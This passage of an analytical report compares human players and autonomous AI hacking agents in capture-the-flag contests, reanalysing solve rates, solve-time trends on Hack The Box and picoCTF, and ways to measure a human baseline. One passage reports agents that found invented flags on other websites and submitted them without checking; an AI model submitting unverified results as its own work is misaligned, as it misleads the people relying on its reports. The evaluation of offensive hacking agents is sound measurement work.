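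The same may be true of MirrorPort, the only Easy challenge that BoxPwnr never solved. It appears to be the Easy web challenge that diemoeve lists at 1,000 points in a companion post, which suggests that very few people solved it too. Testing whether people and agents differ therefore requires human solve rates for each challenge, not only difficulty labels.

### Seventeen challenges for people and agents

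*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* includes those rates. This is the February 2026 study in which the best autonomous agent scored enough for second place. Researchers from William & Mary and IBM held a 24-hour contest on a university campus with 17 new challenges, of which nine were Easy, six Medium and two Hard. The published percentages imply that 43 human teams took part. Each of the 12 agents ran one of three Claude models and had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a larger budget each time.

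The agents worked alone, but the researchers gave 41 of the 95 human participants a chat assistant that ran the same three Claude models, and 38 used it. Their most common tactic was to hand over a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". The human solve rates therefore include some of the models' work, which probably makes people and agents look more alike than they would without AI help.

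These seven challenges show some of the largest differences:

| Challenge | Subject | Human teams | Agents | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | Other (logic) | 44.2% | 91.7% | +47.5 |
| W2 | Web | 4.7% | 33.3% | +28.7 |
| C2 | Cryptography | 51.2% | 75.0% | +23.8 |
| F3 | Forensics | 11.6% | 33.3% | +21.7 |
| C3 | Cryptography | 25.6% | 41.7% | +16.1 |
| R2 | Reverse engineering | 34.9% | 25.0% | −9.9 |
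| C1 | Cryptography | 62.8% | 33.3% | −29.5 |

The researchers give the difference on O3 as 51.16 points, but their percentages, 91.67 and 44.19, differ by 47.48. This is probably a copying error, because 51.16 is the human solve rate on C2, which appears in the sentence before.

Another reason their figures for whole subjects are misleading is that they add up the differences for individual challenges instead of averaging them. They report that agents outperformed people by 55.62 points in the "other" category, although the agents' average solve rate there was only 28.3 per cent.

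| Subject | Challenges | Human average | Agent average | Average difference in points | Printed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics | 4 | 32.6% | 43.8% | +11.2 | +44.76 |
| Cryptography | 3 | 46.5% | 50.0% | +3.5 | +10.47 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 | 20.2% | 16.7% | −3.5 | −10.47 |
| Web | 2 | 7.0% | 20.8% | +13.9 | +27.72 |
| Other | 5 | 17.2% | 28.3% | +11.1 | +55.62 |

Reverse engineering is the only subject in which people did better than the agents, and the evidence is weak. The 12 agents succeeded in six of their 36 attempts at the three challenges, and two more successes would have put them ahead. Most of the failures came from the weaker models and frameworks. The two best agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, each solved two of the three challenges.

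One of the failures also had more to do with the agent's environment than with its reasoning. The challenge used a program with a graphical interface, and the best agent, which had only a command line, spent its budget trying to make the program run. After its developers told it to study the code instead and gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, it found the flag. An agent with a virtual screen and an open connection might have found the challenge much easier.

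Some reverse engineering puzzles are very easy for language models. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie describes designing several to take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a model almost no time. Organisers could then check how quickly each team submitted those flags and look more closely at the fast teams for breaches of the contest's AI rules. This method works only if what is difficult for people differs from what is difficult for models.

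### How far the two orders agree

The challenges that were harder for people were mostly harder for agents too, although the researchers emphasise the mismatches. Of the 136 possible pairs among the 17 challenges, 121 had no tie in either group's solve rates, and in 108 of those (89 per cent) the same challenge was harder for both groups. Human results were therefore a good guide to agents' results in this contest, though the chat assistant probably strengthened the agreement.

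Two challenges, C1 and R2, account for nine of the 13 disagreements. C1 is especially informative because it can be compared with two other cryptography challenges, C2 and C3. The agents' scores imply that C1 was Easy, C2 Medium and C3 Hard, and the human solve rates follow the same order, at 63, 51 and 26 per cent. Of the nine agents that solved at least one of the three, all solved C2, five solved C3 and only four solved C1.

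Claude Code with Opus 4.1 solved the Medium and Hard cryptography challenges but failed the Easy one, C1. Four other agents solved only the Medium one. A company could truthfully advertise that such an agent solves Hard cryptography challenges, but customers would be wrong to assume that it could also solve the Easy ones. The researchers don't explain why the agents found C1 difficult.

A more dramatic example in the study comes from a misprint in one table, which credits the best framework, running the small Haiku 3.5 model, with one of the two Hard challenges, although it solved only two of the nine Easy ones. This agent finished with 1,100 points from three solves, which matches two Easy challenges and one Medium one. A Hard challenge alone was worth 1,000 points.

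### Testing the difference with an item-response model

With only 12 related agents, some of these reversals could be chance. An item-response model, the type of model behind the time-horizon curve, could test this. In its simplest form, the probability that solver i succeeds on task j is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

As in the time-horizon formula, θᵢ is the solver's ability, but this model estimates the task's difficulty, bⱼ, from which solvers solved which tasks instead of from human time. Each task has the same difficulty for every solver, so a stronger solver is more likely to succeed on every task, but the tasks rank from easiest to hardest in the same order for everyone.

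The model also predicts that if one solver's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are twice as high on one task as on another, the same should be true for every other solver. Among the human teams, 27 solved C1 and 16 didn't, while 19 solved O3 and 24 didn't, so their odds were about 2.1 times as high on C1 as on O3. Among the agents, 4 solved C1 and 8 didn't, while 11 solved O3 and 1 didn't, so their odds on C1 were only about a twentieth of their odds on O3.

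The two comparisons differ by a factor of 47. Odds for a whole group follow the rule only approximately, but that is a very large departure. On the other hand, this is one of the most extreme of 136 pairs, and if one more agent had failed O3 the factor would have been 21. A proper test would use all the tasks at once, by adding a term for agents:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − bⱼ − dⱼgᵢ)))

The value of gᵢ is 1 for an agent and 0 for a human team, so dⱼ is the extra difficulty that task j has for agents. A researcher would fit the model once with every dⱼ set to zero and once with the dⱼ values free to vary, then check which version better predicts results left out of the fitting. If the second version predicts them clearly better, people and agents don't share one scale of difficulty. Exam designers use a similar method to find questions that are unusually hard for one group of students after allowing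 for differences in overall ability.

That allowance is the main reason to use the method here. If agents are better than the human teams at everything, their higher θ accounts for it and the dⱼ terms stay near zero. The dⱼ terms have to average zero across the tasks, because agents that are better at everything would produce the same results as a set of tasks that are all easier for agents.

These terms can make a large difference to an agent's success rate. Suppose a Hard task has a difficulty of 2 and an Easy one a difficulty of 0. An agent with an ability of 2 should solve the Hard task 50 per cent of the time and the Easy one 88 per cent of the time. If the Easy task has an extra difficulty of 3 for agents, the agent's success rate on it falls to 27 per cent, while its rate on the Hard task stays at 50 per cent.

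The order of difficulty also varies among people, since a cryptographer and a web specialist will struggle with different challenges. Researchers should therefore use the same test to compare two randomly chosen halves of the human teams, and to compare novices with experts. The difference between people and agents matters only if it is larger than these differences among people.

Hack The Box probably has the best data for this test, from 1,078 teams that faced the same 36 challenges. It would need to separate teams that tried a challenge and failed from teams that never opened it, because otherwise a lack of time or interest would look like a lack of ability in the model. The 120 AI-assisted teams also had human help, so the test would measure what is hard for people working with agents. The order of difficulty might be different for autonomous agents.

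UMass CTF's *UMassCTF 2026* (2026) describes another possible source. The contest offered the same challenges in a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one, created in response to players' use of AI. Teams chose their own division, so one may have been stronger overall. The model can allow for that, but not for Old Fashioned teams that used AI anyway.

Researchers would still need to test autonomous agents separately, using models from several companies, because all 12 agents in the 2026 study used Claude. The strongest current models may fail too few challenges at this level to show which are harder for them. Researchers would then have to use harder challenges or include weaker models, though the order of difficulty may be different for weaker models.

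## Player solve times from 2017 to 2026 and players' own use of AI

Players' use of AI, which led UMass CTF to create its Old Fashioned division, affects the human baseline in every recent comparison. Even without AI, players gain better tools and more practice each year. First-solve times from 2018 and 2026 can therefore differ greatly even if the two machines are equally hard.

Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF*, a March 2026 paper by Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, measures how solve times have changed on Hack The Box. Krell used 0xdf's published walkthroughs to collect first-solve times for 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. The time to the first system own fell by about 16 per cent a year.

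### From 100 minutes to 42

Krell fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the times:

ln t = a + b·y

Here t is the number of minutes from a machine's release to its first system own, y is the release date in years, and a and b are the values that make the line fit best. The slope, b, is about −0.18. Since e^(−0.18) is 0.835, the times fell by about 16.5 per cent a year. Times to the first user own fell at almost the same rate, 16.0 per cent a year.

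At a decline of 16 per cent a year, a first-solve time of 100 minutes falls to 84 minutes after one year and 42 after five. An agent that needs an hour would beat the original time but not the time five years later.

The trend is very unlikely to be due to chance, but release date explains only 12 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of solve times, so it is a poor predictor of the time for any single machine. The trend line also pools all four difficulty tiers, so its slope isn't quite the rate of change for machines with the same label.

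To compare machines within tiers, Krell split them at the public launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, with 286 machines before the split and 137 after. The last column of this table converts each fall into a five-year figure, assuming a steady pace over the roughly 4.3 years between the midpoints of the two periods.

| Label | Median first system own before | Median after | Change | 100 minutes becomes, after five years |
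|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 54.8 min | 28.9 min | −47% | 48 min |
| Medium | 106.0 min | 72.5 min | −32% | 64 min |
| Hard | 261.1 min | 191.1 min | −27% | 70 min |
| Insane | 926.6 min | 302.5 min | −67% | 27 min |

Solve times fell by an average of about 12 per cent a year when each tier is weighted by its number of machines. At that rate, 100 minutes would become 53 after five years. The pooled rate is steeper partly because Insane machines fell from 15 to 11 per cent of releases. The figure for Insane machines is the least certain because only 15 of them came out after the split.

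### Did ChatGPT speed up the fall?

Krell attributes much of the fall in solve times to AI and calls the difference between the two periods a step-down. But a steady decline since 2017 would also make times lower after November 2022 than before it. At 16.5 per cent a year, they would fall by 54 per cent between the midpoints of the two periods even if ChatGPT had no effect, which is more than they fell in three of the four tiers.

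This doesn't show that AI had no effect, since each tier had its own earlier trend, which Krell doesn't publish. Krell says the lines on the chart look steeper after 2022. A direct test would give each label its own starting level and let the slope change at the split:

ln t = a(label) + b·y + c·max(0, y − 2022.9)

The last term is zero for machines released before ChatGPT and grows with each year after it. A clearly negative c would mean that solve times fell faster after ChatGPT's release.

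November 2022 is also early for AI to have started helping the world's fastest hackers. GPT-4 compromised only five of PentestGPT's 13 machines in 2023, and in 2024 no model solved a Cybench task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. If AI agents changed these races, the effect should be largest in 2025. Krell first tried a separate period for agents, but it contained only 17 Hard and five Insane machines, too few for a reliable comparison.

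### More players, prizes and different machines

First-solve times fall as more people compete, and Hack The Box has grown quickly. Paladin Capital Group, an investor, put the platform's membership at over 500,000 at the time of an early funding round. The company reported passing two million members in 2023 (Hack The Box, 2023) and now reports more than four million.

Krell argues that growth in the number of players should shorten solve times about equally in every tier, whereas the largest fall was on Insane machines. But Easy machines had the second-largest fall, so the falls don't simply increase with difficulty. Growth could also affect the tiers unequally, because it shortens the first-solve time more when solve times vary more. In the hypothetical contest used earlier for Cybench, a typical team took four hours and two thirds of teams took between two and eight. Eight times as many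 entrants would cut the likely first-solve time by about a third. If two thirds of teams instead took between one and 16 hours, the same growth would cut it by more than half. Players' times may well vary more on Insane machines, where missing a single idea can delay a player by a day.

The number of serious competitors has probably grown more slowly than membership, though. Hack The Box's first ranked Season had 5,976 participants in 2023, and Season 8 had 8,036 in 2025. In the same hypothetical contest, that increase would make the first solve only about 5 per cent faster. Growth in the number of players could explain a good part of the fall in solve times since 2017, but probably little of the fall since 2023.

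The ranked Seasons, which Krell doesn't mention, are a more serious problem for Krell's argument. According to Hack The Box (2023), the first one began on 4 March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's launch. It offered gift cards and other prizes, awarded five to seven bonus points for each first blood, and gave even free members their own copy of each new machine for the first few days. About nine tenths of the machines in Krell's later period came out after Seasons began, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of Seasons from the effect of AI.

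After the period covered by Krell's data, Hack The Box removed another delay. Its *Dedispawn for all!* (2026) announces that from January every member can start a new machine without waiting for it to boot, and calls this a "huge boon" for people hunting first bloods. The median time to the first user own on Easy machines had already fallen to 12.7 minutes, so saving one minute would cut it by about 8 per cent.

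The machines also changed. On 33 of the 286 earlier machines (12 per cent), someone took full control before anyone had gained ordinary access, or at the same moment, which usually means they found a shortcut. This happened on four of the 137 later machines (3 per cent), perhaps because staff had become better at finding unintended routes. Fewer shortcuts should make first solves slower, so changes in task design may have hidden some of the players' improvement.

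Krell also considers whether published walkthroughs, which teach players reusable techniques, explain the faster solve times. If they did, Krell reasons, the first stage of an attack should have sped up most. The second stage, from ordinary access to full control, sped up more on Medium, Hard and Insane machines, and first user owns on Hard machines didn't speed up at all. On Easy machines, though, the time for the first stage fell by 41 per cent and for the second by 27 per cent. It also isn't clear why walkthroughs should help mainly with the first stage, since they describe both. Better scripts for searching a machine, with or without a language model, may have sped up the second stage.

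### picoCTF's break in 2026

Solve times fell much more abruptly in the picoCTF records. Kearns and colleagues measured how long after a contest opened the first team solved each hard challenge. The median was about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025, and five minutes in 2026. At Krell's rate of 16.5 per cent a year, an eightfold fall would take more than 11 years.

| Measure | Earlier contests | 2026 |
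|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first solve, hard challenges | 309 min (2021) | 29 min |
| Solve rate on hard challenges, whole field | 5 to 7% | over 18% |
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | 71 to 92% | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,500 (2025) | 0 |
| Active newcomers who solved a hard challenge | 20 to 26% in most years | nearly half |

The top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so they differed only in speed. Almost a fifth of the leading teams finished on the first day of the ten-day contest, and one took less than eight hours. In 2025, no leading team finished in a day.

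The logs don't record whether a player used AI on a given challenge. Kearns and colleagues infer AI use by arguing against three other explanations: easier challenges, leaked flags and stronger entrants.

There is a good case that leaked answers don't explain the 2026 solves. Leaks usually produce a late burst of solves by weaker teams, but the 2026 solves came as soon as the contest opened, on new challenges and from top-ranked teams.

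The organisers say that the 2026 challenges were as complex as earlier ones and used types of vulnerability that had once taken days to solve. They know the challenges well, but no group of people working without AI tried both the old and new sets to test their judgement.

Kearns and colleagues' argument against stronger entrants as an explanation doesn't work because it relies on percentiles, which depend on how everyone else performs. They say that a more talented field would have improved across the board, whereas newcomers did better and returning players did worse relative to the field. Of the players who returned before AI tools were common, 84 per cent improved their percentile, compared with 41 per cent of those whose second contest fell after 2023. But an influx of strong newcomers would lower returning players' percentiles even if those players had improved. For the same reason,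 the drop is weak evidence that AI has stopped people from learning.

The field may also have shrunk. Kearns and colleagues count 2,978 teams in 2026, while Anthropic reported 10,460 for the 2025 contest. If both counts use the same definition, the number of teams fell by 72 per cent. If the missing teams were mostly casual ones that would not have solved any hard challenges, their absence alone could have tripled the solve rate.

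Fewer competitors should make the fastest time slower, so a smaller field can't explain the faster first solves. The five-minute median is therefore the white paper's strongest evidence that players used AI. Some players also revealed their AI use when they wrote to the organisers to contest their disqualification. Their agents had found made-up flags on other websites and submitted them without checking.

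The timing fits a University of Warwick study, *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, which reports that many players saw a sudden improvement around January and February 2026. The researchers attribute this to models that could take in a whole challenge and a long record of tool output at once. They also describe a beginners' contest whose organisers believed that language models weren't much help. An agent the researchers built afterwards solved 20 of the contest's challenges in under ten minutes.

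Krell's data stop in October 2025, so they would not show this change. A gradual decline on Hack The Box up to then is compatible with a sharp break at picoCTF in 2026.

### Twelve hours earlier in the company contests

In Hack The Box's yearly contest for business security teams, the median solve came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. Four fifths of the drop came between the 2024 and 2025 contests, before the change that players noticed in early 2026.

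The median can fall without anyone working faster, for example if organisers add more easy challenges or if more casual teams enter, solve the first few tasks and leave. The company describes a "comparable mix" of difficulty across the three years in one caption of its brief, but writes in the note beneath it that the mix changed.

The number of teams that solved every challenge is a little more informative. It rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026, even though ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) reports that the set of challenges grew. A larger set is harder to complete unless the added challenges are easy.

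The 2026 contest also let teams register separate accounts for AI agents, and 54 teams did so.

| Final rank in 2026 | Teams | Teams with an agent account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 25 | 17 (68%) |
| 26 to 100 | 75 | 16 (21%) |
| Below 100 | not given | 21 |

Agents may improve a team's results, but stronger teams may also be quicker to adopt them. Hack The Box told ITPro that the findings don't establish that AI caused better results.

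The agent accounts submitted only 4.2 per cent of the flags. Even if all of those flags arrived in the first minutes, removing them would shift the median only to the solve now at the 52nd percentile, which is unlikely to be many hours later. The agent accounts therefore can't explain much of the fall by themselves.

Players' own use of AI could explain more of it. Hack The Box let every player use AI as a co-pilot, so a team with no agent account could still have used a chatbot on every challenge. At least 17 of the top 25 teams therefore used AI, and the other eight can't be treated as humans working without it.

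| Records | Unlikely as the main cause | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 423 machines, 2017 to 2025 | Chance | AI, more players, Seasons, better scripts, changed machines |
| picoCTF, 2021 to 2026 | Slow gains in skill, leaked flags, more entrants | AI, easier challenges, a stronger field |
| Company contests, 2024 to 2026 | Registered agent accounts | AI used by people, changed challenges, better preparation |

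Players' use of AI is the best explanation for the changes in picoCTF in 2026, because several measures changed at once and too quickly for ordinary practice to explain. For Hack The Box machines up to 2025, AI is one of several causes, and nobody has measured how much it contributed. In the company contests, the challenges themselves changed, so it is hard to tell even how much faster players became.

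### Two errors in opposite directions

Recent platform records may include solve times from players who used AI agents similar to the one being tested, so using these records as a human baseline can make the new agent look weaker relative to unaided people than it is. For example, if the first team to solve a challenge had an agent do the work in five minutes, a new agent's ten-minute solve doesn't show that it is slower than an unaided person.

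Older records lead to the opposite error, overstating an agent's advantage over human hackers. The fastest player of 2018 had no chatbot, fewer published attacks to study, and worse tools for searching a machine. An agent tested in 2026 has the newer attacks and better tools, so some of its advantage over the 2018 player comes from resources that a good hacker in 2026 would also have.

CAI looks fairly close to the best human players when compared with first solves from before ChatGPT, but far behind them when compared with first solves since. Its median time on the five Easy machines in its 2025 test was 85 minutes, which is 1.6 times the typical first solve time on Easy machines from the earlier period and 2.9 times that from the later one.

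Drift in the human times also affects time horizons. Peters estimated in 2025 that the hacking horizon doubled every five months, or 2.4 times a year. If researchers had timed each year's tasks with that year's fastest players, whose times fell by 16.5 per cent a year, the measured length of a task of fixed difficulty would shrink by about a quarter of a doubling each year (log₂ 0.835 is −0.26). The measured horizon would then double 2.14 times a year, or once every 5.6 months, which is a small error.

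picoCTF's first-solve time fell from 40 minutes to five in a single year. That is three halvings, more than the 2.4 doublings that Peters's trend would give the models in the same time. A horizon based on picoCTF's first solves in each year would therefore appear to shrink even though the models had improved greatly.

### Dating the baseline and watching the players

The easiest remedy is to publish the date of every human time, along with what AI the rules allowed. A claim such as "faster than the first solver of this machine in 2019" stays true even as players change. Keeping the old times fixed also allows successive agents to be compared against the same times. However, old machines have public walkthroughs, so the tasks whose human times are least affected by AI are also the ones whose solutions are most likely to be in a model's training data.

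For new tasks, Krell suggests a "Solved with AI" box that players tick when they submit a flag. Even imperfect answers would be better than none, but people racing for first blood have the most reason to lie or stay silent. A yes-or-no answer would also hide large differences in how people use AI, since a player who asks one question and a player who delegates the whole challenge would both tick the box. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, researchers logged players' conversations with a chat assistant and found that lower-scoring teams handed over larger tasks as the contest went on.

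Solve times alone are risky evidence of undeclared AI use, because some people were extremely fast before these tools existed. In 2021, the veteran player who wrote *The CTF scene is dead* solved every challenge in a 48-hour solo contest in two hours. RITSEC's organisers, who allowed limited AI use but not fully automated solves, banned about 100 teams in 2026. According to the Warwick researchers, the organisers used timing only to decide whom to investigate. The evidence came from written explanations required of prize contenders, interviews about the hardest challenges, and invented flags of a kind that models produce but people almost never do.

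Organisers can also ban AI and watch the players. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids even code autocompletion that uses a language model. The UK Cyber Team held a final on locked-down laptops that blocked copying and pasting. One competitor still reached an AI feature through a search page, and the organisers detected this by inspecting network traffic. These checks work when everyone is in one room, but online qualifiers, which supply most of the large human samples, can't use them.

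Finalists competing in person are also an unusual group because they have already beaten most of the field. Their solve times are therefore a baseline for experts, and some may have used AI to reach the final if the qualifiers were online. Kearns and colleagues favour comparisons within classrooms and clubs, where people can see each other work. Those comparisons would give a baseline for students.

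A separate online division for people playing without AI would be larger, but they would need a reason to enter. KalmarCTF, another hacking contest, offered a human-only scoreboard with no prizes. The Warwick researchers interviewed a player who had seen a similar division attract little interest because it had no prizes. Prizes would attract more people but also give them more reason to cheat.

Paid studies can supervise people remotely. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark, researchers told the participants they timed not to use AI. They asked those hired through the freelance site Upwork to run a time tracker that captured their screens, to check both their hours and whether they used AI. Pay didn't depend on how long a task took, so nobody earned more by overstating their time. The tracker wouldn't show a chatbot used on a second device, though.

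Evaluators of hacking agents now need two human baselines, one for people working without AI and one for people working with it. Researchers could get both by giving new machines to professionals and randomly deciding who may use AI on which machine. The solve times without AI would show how an agent compares with unaided people, and the times with AI would show how it compares with people working as many now do. Researchers would still need to report when they collected each set, and the times with AI would probably go out of date sooner.
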